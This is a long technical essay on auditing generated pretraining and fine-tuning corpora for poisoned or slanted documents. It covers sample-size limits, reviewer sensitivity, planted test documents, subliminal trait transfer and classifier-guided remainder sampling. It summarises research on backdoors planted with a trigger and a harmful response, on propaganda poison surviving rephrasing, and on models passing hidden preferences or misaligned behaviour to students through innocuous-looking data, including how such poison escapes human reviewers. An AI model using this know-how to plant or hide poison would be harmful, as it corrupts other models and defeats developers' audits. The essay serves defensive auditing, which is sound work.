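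The number of bad documents may not be the only thing that matters. In the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, larger models had larger corpora, so the number needed could have looked constant only because the required share fell as the models grew. Their runs with models of a fixed size are evidence against this, but the pretraining runs among them went no further than 40 tokens per weight. A model with 2 billion weights that trained on the whole of FinePhrase would process 243 tokens per weight, six times as many. Perhaps 250 documents would no longer be enough to change such a model, but it would be unwise to rely on that without a test.

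### Accidental faults and generated corpora

In all the poisoning experiments described here, researchers planted the bad documents on purpose. They did not test whether a few hundred accidental ones can change a model in the same way.

This seems unlikely for a generator's scattered mistakes. Planted documents all teach the same response to the same cue, so their effects add up. If one generated document gets a sum wrong and another invents a client for an architect, they teach different things, and 250 such errors don't produce one behaviour. The harm to the model should depend mainly on how common the errors are.

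A systematic fault could act more like a planted backdoor. If a generator produced the same garbled ending whenever a source page contained a certain rare phrase, the resulting documents would link a cue to a response, although nobody intended it. If a few hundred of these documents were enough to teach a model the link, an accident could take as few documents to change a model as an attack does. Somebody could test this with fairly little compute by introducing such a fault into a small generator, but none of these experiments did.

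Evidence is similarly lacking for corpora written entirely by models. Hu and colleagues pretrained on filtered web text, as did the propaganda researchers, and Pythia was trained on a mixture of existing human-written sources. Some of the fine-tuning sets were generated conversations, but they held thousands of examples rather than a billion. Generated text tends to be more repetitive than web text, which might make a planted cue easier for a model to learn or might make no difference.

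The closest evidence is on whether poison survives when a model rewrites it. The propaganda researchers planted different kinds of poison in web pages and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of pages, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. When the poison combined a trigger with a harmful answer, the harmful content survived in 70% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%.

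Rephrasing therefore protects quite well against the kind of backdoor in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, if the poison enters through the source pages. If 250 such pages reached a generator that made four documents from each, as FinePhrase's did, only about a dozen of those documents would still contain gibberish. If the pages contained false claims instead, about 650 documents would still contain them, more than the attacker planted. Both figures assume that FinePhrase's prompts preserve poison as often as the paraphrasing prompt did, which nobody has checked. The researchers did not train models on the rephrased pages. Rephrasing also does nothing about documents that somebody adds to the corpus after the generator has finished.

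### Which harms a limit on the share covers

In a corpus of a billion documents, a sample of 10,000 with no bad documents is good evidence against any harm that requires more than 0.03% of the corpus to be bad. Such harms include a generator's steady mistakes and most of the damage that bad text does to a model's general quality, unless that damage grows unusually fast while bad text is still a small share of the corpus.

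The sample would also probably detect very heavy poisoning. If somebody planted 500,000 documents, the number used for Hu and colleagues' strongest results, they would make up 0.05% of the corpus. The sample should then contain about five of them, and it would miss them all less than 1% of the time. But an attacker who planted 2,500 would escape the audit about 97.5% of the time. To rule out even 250, the reviewers would need to read about 12 million documents.

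The limit applies less clearly to planted opinions. In the propaganda experiments, poison at 0.001% of the tokens, well below 0.03%, shifted the larger models' preferences by 11 points before fine-tuning and by about 2 points afterwards. The limit doesn't apply at all to traits that a model can pick up from innocuous text, because reviewers would have no reason to call those documents bad.

Whether a harm follows the count matters less in a small corpus, where a low share also means a low count. By the rule of three, a clean sample of n documents from a corpus of N leaves room for about 3N/n bad ones. If a behaviour has a threshold count of T, the sample is large enough to exclude it when

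n > 3N/T

For a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples and a threshold of 50, the formula gives a sample of 6,000. One person could read that many short examples in a few weeks, and finding no poisoned ones would be real evidence against the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues put into GPT-3.5 Turbo at its usual learning rate. At the highest learning rate they tried, 20 poisoned examples were enough, so the sample would have to be 15,000.

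## Whether reviewers recognise a bad document

The limits so far assume that reviewers recognise every bad document they read, but real reviewers miss some. If they catch 70% of the bad documents they read, the limits rise by about 43%, and auditors can make up for that by reading more documents. But some documents that change a model have nothing visibly wrong with them, and even reading the whole corpus would not give a limit on how many of those it contains.

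### Adding sensitivity to the limit

Sensitivity, written s, is the probability that a reviewer who reads a bad document recognises it as bad. If a share p of the corpus is bad, a random document is both bad and recognised with probability ps. A sample of n documents therefore looks clean with probability

(1 − ps)^n

This is the earlier expression with ps in place of p, so the rule of three now limits ps to about 3/n. Dividing by s gives the limit on the share itself:

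p < 3/(ns)

With 10,000 documents and a sensitivity of 0.7, the limit is 0.043%, or about 430,000 documents in a corpus of a billion.

The sample needed to catch planted documents grows in the same way. A particular planted document is in the sample with probability n/N, and the reviewers then recognise it with probability s, so it escapes with probability 1 − sn/N. Solving as before for a 95% chance of catching at least one of K documents gives

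n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) / s

For 250 planted documents in a billion, the required sample rises from 11.9 million documents to 17 million. The table is for the same corpus, and its reading times are again calculated at one minute per document.

| Sensitivity | Limit on the share after a clean sample of 10,000 | Limit on the count | Documents to read to catch one of 250 | Reading time for one person |
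|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 300,000 | 11.9 million | 99 years |
| 0.7 | 0.043% | 430,000 | 17 million | 142 years |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 600,000 | 23.8 million | 199 years |
| 0.2 | 0.15% | 1.5 million | 59.6 million | 496 years |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 6 million | 238 million | 1,990 years |
| 0 | none | none | impossible | – |

When a corpus contains very few bad documents, the formula can give a sample size larger than the corpus, which means no sample is large enough. If a billion documents include a single bad one and sensitivity is 0.7, reviewers who read everything will still miss it 30% of the time.

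Vets and epidemiologists have worked with this problem for decades, because they often have to show that a region is free of a disease and their tests miss some infected animals. Stevenson lists several formulas for such surveys, all of which allow for an imperfect test. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a survey for African swine fever on Atauro Island in Timor-Leste. The researchers assumed 5,000 animals and a test with a sensitivity of 0.98, and wanted to rule out infection in 10% of the animals. Their calculator gave a sample size of 29 animals, and the rule of three gives 31.

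The correction matters more when the test is weaker. The protocol for England's coronavirus survey, *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, assumed that swabs would detect only 65% of infections, down from about 70% in clinics, because people would be swabbing themselves. If all 476 tests in a district had come back negative, the researchers would have ruled out a prevalence above 1.2%. With a perfect test, they would have ruled out a prevalence above about 0.8%.

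An average sensitivity can hide differences between kinds of fault. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.7 might catch seven in ten of every kind of bad document, or they might catch all of the obvious kinds and none of the subtle ones. In both cases the formula is right for a corpus with the same mixture of faults as the documents used to measure sensitivity. But somebody who plants 250 documents will probably make them all alike and choose a kind that reviewers tend to miss, so an auditor needs a separate value of s for each kind of fault.

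### Why people miss rare things

People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Sensitivity therefore fell from 0.93 to 0.7, although the targets were no harder to see. Later studies found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in luggage and cancers in mammograms.

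Training doesn't seem to remove the tendency to miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review earlier work in which radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same tendency as novices. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner, though they can still tell targets from harmless items about as well as before. Boredom may contribute too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Reviewers who spend five weeks reading tables and word problems may miss bad documents for the same reason.

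It is less clear what happens to people who read documents. Nearly all of this research uses pictures, and the effect is stronger when participants learn after each image whether they were right. In some recent experiments it disappeared without that feedback, which document reviewers seldom get because nobody knows the right answer. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, participants stretched it to include milder cases. Reviewers who had found nothing for a week might therefore start flagging harmless documents instead of missing bad ones.

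The experiments also use targets that are common by an auditor's standards. Caruso and colleagues included only comparisons in which the rare targets appeared in at least 1% of trials. Even breast cancer, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* uses as an example of a rare target, is found in three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America. A share of 0.03% is about ten times rarer than that, and 250 documents in a billion is more than ten thousand times rarer, so the figure of 0.7 may not hold at these rates.

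### How well people judge text

In tests, most people do little better than chance at telling model-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or a model, and were right 50 to 52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review that isn't limited to text, found average accuracies from 28% to 78%. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news items and found that participants could not distinguish the output of any of six model families from human writing. Participants also did worse as they tired.

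These figures are not estimates of s, because a model wrote every document in a generated corpus and recognising model-written text doesn't help a reviewer find the bad ones. Noticing a wrong sum or a dangerous dose is a different task, and probably an easier one. But the studies do suggest that the choice of reviewers matters. People who use language models every day for their writing identified model-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the phrases that revealed it. A reviewer with that experience might notice that a few documents don't read like the generator's usual output, which is one of the few clues that somebody inserted them.

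Direct tests with poisoned text are scarce. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) reports a small pilot in which two of six informed doctoral students picked out the one poisoned text among 100, but it draws no conclusion from so few people. The test should be repeated with more readers and far more clean documents, because auditors currently have no published value of s to use.

### Planted test documents

Auditors can instead test their own reviewers. Someone writes a set of bad documents, mixes them unlabelled into the reviewers' queue, and counts how many the reviewers flag. If the reviewers flag 35 of 50, the estimate of s, the share of bad documents that reviewers catch, is 0.7.

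*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an airport screening system, required in many countries, that projects pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those who miss too many in a month have to retrain.

Fifty test documents give only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 35 of them, the true sensitivity could be from about 0.55 to 0.82. A cautious auditor would use the low end, which raises the limit for a clean sample of 10,000 from 0.043% to about 0.055%. If reviewers find 140 of 200, the range narrows to between 0.63 and 0.76. If they find all 50 of 50, the rule of three applies to their misses, and their sensitivity is probably above 0.94. Using 200 test documents adds only 2% to the reading, so there is little reason to use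 fewer.

Test documents also keep reviewers alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls when only a tenth of the displays contained one. They then added 50 displays, each followed by feedback. For about half the students, the added displays all contained a T and were scattered through the task. The other students got them in one block, and half contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the added ones, with hardly any increase in false alarms. A later experiment suggested that they improved because targets seemed more common. This effect helps an audit, but it means that the measured s applies to reviewers who keep seeing test documents. An auditor can't measure s in the first week, stop planting test documents, and use the same figure for the rest of the reading.

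The test documents should go into the queue and never into the corpus, where they could easily remain after the test ends. Minder and colleagues' canary documents stayed in the training mix after the researchers had dropped the experiments they were for.

The result's biggest weakness is that it holds only for faults like the planted ones. Becker and colleagues tested this by asking people to look for either a T or an O and varying how often each appeared in the extra displays. People improved mainly at finding the letter they had been shown more often. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned to look towards shapes like that letter rather than to search more thoroughly. Reviewers who keep finding planted gibberish may therefore get much better at spotting gibberish without getting better at noticing a false claim about a drug.

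Animal-disease surveys have a related problem. According to *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, a blood test for this cattle disease detected 83% of infections under experimental conditions but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials found 75 to 80%, and the planners chose 80%. Vets could check their laboratory figure against real herds, but an auditor has no comparable collection of real attacks on generated corpora. The field value of s for planted documents is therefore a guess, and an attacker is trying to make it as low as possible.

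It therefore helps to plant several kinds of test document and report a value of s and a limit for each. People outside the audit team should write some of the documents, with instructions to get them past the reviewers. Even so, the tests can't measure how well reviewers notice faults that nobody thought to include.

### False alarms and second readings

Reviewers also flag good documents. Suppose they wrongly flag 0.3% of them, the false-alarm rate of the cattle test. In a sample of 10,000, they will raise about 30 false alarms, give or take ten. If 0.03% of the corpus is bad, the sample contains about three bad documents, and three extra flags would be too few to distinguish from the normal variation in false alarms.

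Disease surveys often allow for false alarms by accepting a certain number of positive results. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives an example in which surveyors who test 500 people for tapeworm can accept up to 14 positives and still conclude that fewer than 1% are infected. They need to know the false-alarm rate accurately, because if they overestimate it, they will dismiss real infections as errors and might wrongly declare the region free of disease.

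Documents are easier to recheck than blood samples, because somebody can read them again. An expert can review thirty flagged documents in an afternoon, including checking the facts, but may also make mistakes. If reviewers flag 70% of bad documents and the expert confirms 90% of those, the sensitivity of the whole procedure is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. Test documents should go through both steps so that the measured sensitivity includes the expert's errors.

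In an audit of a huge corpus, a second reviewer should read new documents rather than reread the first reviewer's. The limit depends on n × s, the number of distinct documents read times the share of bad ones caught. If each reviewer catches 70% of bad documents and their misses are independent, two who read the same 10,000 documents together catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%, so n × s is 9,100. If they read 10,000 different documents each, it is 14,000. Separate reading gives the higher figure at any sensitivity above zero, because 2s is larger than 1 − (1 − s)², which equals 2s − s². Double reading makes more sense for a small fine-tuning set, where the reviewers may run out of unread documents.

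A document that fools one reader will often fool another, so their misses are unlikely to be independent. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Becker and colleagues cite one visual search study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. The two searchers in the second study worked together. People who read separately, without seeing each other's verdicts, may do better.

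A small amount of double reading can help estimate s. If one reader finds 15 bad documents and a colleague working separately finds 12 of those 15, the colleague's sensitivity is about 0.8. The estimate will be too high if some bad documents are hard for both readers to recognise, and a sample with no bad documents gives no estimate.

### When no single document is wrong

All of this assumes that a bad document contains something a careful person could object to. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output although no document mentions it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025. They instructed a model to love owls, for example, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. After they fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. (Researchers call the model that writes the data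 the teacher. It corresponds to the generator here, and the model trained on its output is the student.)

A reviewer could read every one of these lists and find only numbers. For this kind of document, s is zero or so close to it that 3/(ns) sets no useful limit. Language models do no better. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that a model shown hundreds or thousands of the examples could not identify the hidden trait.

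The effect is less mysterious if one thinks of it as many tiny pushes. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain that most training examples have some small positive or negative correlation with any given behaviour, even when their meaning has nothing to do with it. Instructing a model to love owls slightly changes the probability of everything it writes, including numbers. The evidence that a document d gives about the instruction is

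log P(d | instruction) − log P(d | no instruction)

Suppose each document is just 1% more probable with the instruction than without it. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from one such document, but 10,000 of them are together 1.01^10,000 times as probable, a 44-digit number. Training responds to this combined effect, which a reviewer doesn't see when reading one document at a time.

According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a generator and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on anything the generator wrote moves the student's weights towards the generator's. This would happen with recipes or computer code as much as with numbers. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, so for a while it looked as if developers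 could avoid the problem by using an unrelated generator.

### Transfer between different models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) tested that hope on small models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had released versions that differ in one respect at a time. The researchers gave a generator a favourite animal, filtered the numbers it wrote, and fine-tuned students on them. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded every control's, and its margin over its matched control in those runs.

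| Generator and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
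| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Two sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row, far more often than chance would explain, so using an unrelated generator does not fully prevent it. Transfer was usually much weaker between different models, and the medians overstate it because they exclude failed runs. There were exceptions, including one run with different starting weights and data order in which the student gained 61 points.

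The researchers then asked what in the numbers carried the preference. They counted how often the biased generator began its lists with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing every number independently according to those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. Between copies of the same model, these lists produced 40 to 92% of the transfer that the real lists produced in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger models trained to follow instructions, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. So a simple count of numbers or words might expose a hidden preference in some corpora, but an auditor couldn't rely on it.

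Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, showed that a model could pick up a liking for a country, a religion or a politician from another company's model through short, helpful answers to everyday requests, even after the researchers had removed visible references to the subject. They tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the transfer. Software with exact instructions on what to look for flagged less than 6% of the documents, about the same share as similar software flagged in clean data. In the data that carried a liking for Britain, some of the flagged answers contained British expressions such as "bin liners". A human reader might notice that phrase but would have no reason to call the document bad. The researchers saw nothing wrong with the documents, but did not formally test human reviewers.

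Aden-Ali and colleagues selected examples that leaned very slightly towards a behaviour from an existing dataset of ordinary answers, so they did not need a biased generator. Models trained on the selection took on a preference, a harmful persona, or the habit of answering in a language that did not appear in the data. The same selection worked on models of different designs. The researchers truncated the answers but added nothing to them, so filtering a generated corpus could in principle introduce a trait that was not there before.

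### How much this says about large corpora

A small model that likes bears is very different from a dangerous one. Tang and colleagues studied preferences for animals, with a few tests on trees and colours, and did most of their detailed work on a model with 160 million weights. Some of their strongest results between different Pythia models came after enough fine-tuning to worsen the student's general predictions. In OLMo, fine-tuning did little such damage.

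Some researchers doubt that the effect is general. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common shortcut in which developers train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), argues that the effect appears however many weights are added, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Tang and colleagues also produced it while training all the weights of their smallest Pythia model. LoRA therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may make the effect easier to produce.

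Traits other than animal preferences can also be transmitted. Cloud and colleagues transmitted misaligned behaviour, and the preferences in *Phantom Transfer* included political ones. A developer whose generator had picked up a harmful tendency would have good reason to worry about fine-tuning another copy of the same model on its output.

The case is weaker for pretraining on a billion documents. All of these experiments fine-tuned a model that was already at least partly pretrained. The fine-tuning usually used a few thousand or tens of thousands of examples. None pretrained a model from scratch on the output of a biased generator. Tang and colleagues found that a student's ability to acquire a preference develops during pretraining. When students learned from the generator's probabilities instead of its text, those taken 2,000 steps into a 143,000-step pretraining run acquired almost none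 of the preference, but those taken at 4,000 steps did acquire it. When students learned from lists of numbers, strong transfer appeared much later in pretraining. This suggests that a bias in the data would have little effect at the very start of pretraining but could still affect the model during most of the run.

Diluting biased documents seems to weaken their effect, unlike with backdoors. Draganov and colleagues found that the effect depended on the share of biased documents, and that 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A few hundred such documents in a billion would probably do nothing. The realistic danger is a generator that puts the same slant into everything it writes. A limit on the share of biased documents would protect against this if reviewers could recognise them.

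### What statistics on a whole corpus could reveal

Software can add up small signals that a reader can't see. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, did this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They took each document's embedding, subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset. The average pointed towards words related to the hidden subject, such as "telly", "bloke" and "chap" for one dataset with a hidden liking for Britain.

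When an unbiased copy of the generator was available for comparison, a related word appeared among the 20 nearest in 97% of cases, with false matches 7% of the time. When only other models were available, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method often found the general area but not the exact subject, and it confused Reagan with Stalin. It also can't show whether a dataset favours or attacks its subject. A developer auditing its own corpus is well placed to use the method because it has the prompts and the generator, but an unbiased copy may not exist if the bias was there from the beginning.

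Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026; a different Hu from the one who studied backdoors in agents) searched for the hidden instruction directly in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Their program looks for the instruction that makes the data most predictable, because no instruction should do this better than the one the generator was given. On lists of numbers from generators told to love an animal, it named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also worked when the researchers mixed in unrelated numbers, as long as the mixture still changed a student model's preference. It was much less reliable when they created the bias by altering the generator's internal activity instead of giving it an instruction. That case more closely resembles a generator that acquired its bias in training.

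Both methods start with a topic or an instruction that can be put into words, but the method of Egan and colleagues doesn't need one. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same generator and compare how the weights change. Skills should vary from one dataset to another, whereas a trait that the generator puts into everything should change the weights in nearly the same way each time. They divide the average change in each direction by its variance to find the consistent part, then exaggerate that part in a model to see what it does. A corpus like FinePhrase, with its four prompt templates, would supply suitable datasets. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to interpret the result. The tests so far used animal preferences in one model with 7 billion weights.

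None of these tools can certify that a corpus carries no hidden trait. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes one kind of trait that none of its audits of the finished model detected, because the trait was not tied to any particular word.

Still, such tools fit well with random sampling. Hu and colleagues worked with sets of 10,000 examples, the same size as the sample that reviewers read in the earlier scenarios. If a generator has slanted a whole corpus, a random sample of 10,000 documents will have the same slant, so a developer could run the software on the documents that reviewers have just passed. This would not help find 250 documents planted among a billion, because the sample would almost certainly contain none of them.

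## Using classifiers to choose what people read

In an audit, a classifier is a program that scores every document in the corpus by how likely it is to be bad. If it gives high scores to the kind of bad document being sought, people can find most of a few hundred among a billion by reading only the highest-scoring documents, a small fraction of what they would have to read at random. It is much harder to show how many the classifier missed, because people still have to read a sample of the low-scoring documents.

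### A million flagged documents

The developer picks a cut-off, and the classifier flags every document that scores above it. Recall is the fraction of bad documents that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the fraction of good documents that it flags, and precision is the fraction of flagged documents that are bad.

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) used a language model to find police reports in which somebody had already blacked out names. In a small test, its recall was 92.5% and its precision 64.9%, which is a typical pair of figures. They only wanted to exclude such reports from their study, so they could accept losing some usable ones as well.

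Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the corpus of one billion documents with 250 bad ones. It flags 225 bad documents and about a million good ones. At a minute each, one person could read them all in a little over eight years, or a hundred people could in a month. If the same people read a million random documents instead, they would have a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 bad ones.

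Reviewers would still see only one bad document in about 4,400, so they would be as likely to lose concentration as when reading a random sample. If they recognise 70% of the bad documents they read, they will find about 158 of the 225, or 63% of the original 250. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) warn lawyers that recall rates multiply in this way, so a search with 70% recall followed by reviewers with 70% recall finds only 49% of the relevant documents.

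The developer could also delete all the flagged documents unread. This would remove 0.1% of the corpus, including all 225 planted documents that were flagged, and wouldn't depend on the reviewers' skill. Reading some of the flagged documents is still worthwhile, because finding one planted document would show that somebody had tampered with the corpus.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is hard to achieve. The classifier that Minder and colleagues used to look for harmful web pages flagged 4.7% of all pages at the chosen cut-off, most of them wrongly. If a classifier flagged that share of a billion documents, one person would need about 390 years to read the flagged ones. A higher cut-off flags fewer documents but lowers recall.

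In the example, 25 bad documents remain. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100, so 25 would probably be too few for that attack. But the developer doesn't know that only 25 are left.

### Weights for unequal samples

To estimate how many bad documents a corpus contains, reviewers can sample the flagged documents more heavily than the rest, provided they correct for it afterwards. If a document had probability π of selection and turns out to be bad, they count it as 1/π bad documents:

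estimated number of bad documents = sum of 1/π over the bad documents found

Each bad document in the corpus adds 1/π to this sum with probability π, and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore one, so the estimate is right on average whatever probabilities the auditor chose, as long as none of them is zero.

In a hypothetical corpus of a million documents, 1,000 are bad. A classifier flags 10,000 documents, including 900 of the bad ones. Reviewers have time to read 2,000. If they read a random 1,000 of the flagged documents and a random 1,000 of the rest, they will find about 90 bad ones. That is 4.5% of what they read, 45 times the true share of 0.1%. Weighting each bad document by the number of documents it represents removes this bias. Each one found in the flagged group counts as 10, and each one found in the rest counts as 990.

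The table gives the typical error (the standard deviation) of the estimate for three ways of dividing the same 2,000 readings. The last column is for a useless classifier, whose 10,000 flagged documents include only 10 of the bad ones.

| Documents read | Typical error, 900 bad documents flagged | Typical error, 10 bad documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random from the whole corpus | 710 | 710 |
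| 1,000 flagged, 1,000 others | 330 | 990 |
| 450 flagged, 1,550 others | 280 | 790 |

Dividing the readings equally cuts the error by more than half with the good classifier, but makes the estimate worse with the useless one, because reviewers spend half their time on 1% of the corpus where bad documents are no more common than elsewhere. In this example, the equal division beats a simple random sample only if the classifier flags more than half of the bad documents.

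The best division for the good classifier assigns more than three-quarters of the readings to documents the classifier did not flag. These include only 100 of the 1,000 bad documents, but they are the main source of uncertainty in the estimate. If reviewers read 1,000 of them, they will find no bad ones about 90% of the time and estimate a total near 900. Otherwise they will usually find one, and the estimate will jump to about 1,900.

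An auditor can also sample each document with a probability that rises with its classifier score. A minimum probability for low-scoring documents keeps the estimate valid and protects against an attacker who has learned to get low scores.

Walia and colleagues built software that removes names and other clues to race from police reports before prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. A second language model, which they call a critic, checked 4,879 documents for anything the software had missed. To check the critic, the researchers divided the documents into two strata by length. They planned to have a person read about 80 of the 2,081 documents with fewer than 250 words and about 20 of the 2,798 longer ones. The selection probabilities were 0.0384 and 0.00715, so each sampled short document represented 26 documents and each long one represented 140. The sample contained 103 documents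 instead of 100 because each document was selected or skipped by its own random draw.

In its simplest form, the correction starts with the critic's count for all the documents, then adds or subtracts the weight of each document on which the person disagreed with the critic. The critic's mistakes then cancel out on average, even if the critic tends to make the same mistakes as the software it is checking. The corrected estimate was that 3.3% of reports still contained something that California law required the software to remove.

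That figure covers only reports with longer narratives, and the person had read just 25 long documents. If the critic had been wrong about one long document in ten, a sample of 25 would have contained no such mistake 7% of the time. The check could therefore detect only a badly biased critic. An auditor of a generated corpus could use the same method, with a model judging millions of documents and people judging a few thousand, but very rare faults would require far more human readings.

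### The remainder sample

Lawyers had to deal with missed documents long before developers did. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case, which may mean searching millions of emails. Software selects the documents likely to be relevant, people read those, and usually nobody reads the rest. To check what the software missed, lawyers draw a random sample of the documents it did not select, called a remainder sample. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines "elusion" as the proportion of unselected documents that are relevant, so lawyers also call the check an elusion test.

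Reading only the selected documents can be misleading. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched files about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had found 20%, but 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, which may be why they were confident.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reading only flagged documents, however many, cannot put an upper limit on how many bad documents the classifier missed. The proof compares two corpora with identical flagged documents. The unflagged documents could be anything in the first corpus and are all bad in the second. Someone who reads only flagged documents sees the same evidence in both, so any limit that is valid for the second corpus must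 allow for every unflagged document being bad.

A small remainder sample isn't much better when bad documents are very rare. As Grossman and Cormack point out, if 1% of documents are relevant, a search that returns nothing has an elusion of only 1%. In the corpus with 250 bad documents, a remainder sample of 10,000 would almost always be clean even if the classifier had flagged nothing.

Lawyers often read about 2,400 documents because a standard formula gives that sample size for a margin of error of two percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules* calls this an "odd fixation", and *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that people selling eDiscovery services have grossly exaggerated how accurately a sample can measure recall. In a corpus of a billion documents, two percentage points is 20 million documents.

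The classifier in the example leaves 999 million documents unflagged. Using the same formula as for the whole corpus, reviewers would have to read 11.9 million of these and find no bad ones to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 250 are bad. Removing the flagged million reduces the number they must read by only about 12,000.

A cleverer way of choosing what to read would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of readings for any audit, including one that uses what it has found to choose what to read next. Suppose an audit may approve a corpus with 250 or more missed documents at most 5% of the time, and must approve one with none at least 95% of the time. When no documents have been missed, the audit needs at least 3.6 million readings on average, or 30 years' work for one person. Simple random reading needs about three times that.

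Recall is even harder to prove. If reviewers find all 225 bad documents in the flagged pile and none in a sample of 10,000 from the remainder, the remainder could still contain about 299,000 bad documents. The reviewers can then conclude only that the classifier's recall is at least 0.075%, although it is really 90%. With a sample of 11.9 million and still no bad documents, they could conclude that it is at least 47%.

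The remainder sample is still useful for more common faults, and Grossman and Cormack suggest a good way to run it. They draw 400 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 400 that reviewers had rejected, and 1,600 that the software had excluded. An expert then reads all 2,400 in mixed order without knowing which group each came from. This measures the reviewers' mistakes as well as the software's. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives similar advice, because a remainder sample on its own can make recall look higher than it is. In a corpus audit, mixing flagged and unflagged documents also keeps reviewers from assuming that everything they read is fine.

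If the remainder sample contains bad documents and the developer improves the classifier in response, they need a fresh sample to check the new version, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress.

### What a known recall adds

An auditor who assumes nothing about the unflagged documents needs at least 3.6 million readings, but one who knows the classifier's recall needs far fewer.

Auditors can measure a classifier's recall with test documents, the same way they measure reviewers' sensitivity. Because no one has to read these documents, auditors can use thousands of them and estimate recall precisely, but the estimate again holds only for the kinds of document they thought to write.

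Suppose the true recall for some kind of planted document is 90%, and the developer deletes everything the classifier flags. An attacker who needs 250 documents to remain must then plant about 2,500. A random sample of 1.2 million documents, drawn from the whole corpus before the deletion, has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. One person could read that sample in ten years, whereas the sample needed for the same chance without the classifier would take 99 years.

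Reading a random sample of the flagged pile is more efficient still. The pile would hold about 2,250 of the planted documents among a million good ones, so a sample of 1,330 would have a 95% chance of including at least one and would take about 22 hours to read. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of recall, assuming a false-positive rate of 0.1% and reviewers who recognise every bad document.

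| Recall for the planted kind | Documents to plant for 250 to survive | Random readings from the whole corpus | Random readings from the flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 11.9 million | impossible |
| 50% | 500 | 6 million | 11,900 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 1.2 million | 1,330 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 120,000 | 124 |

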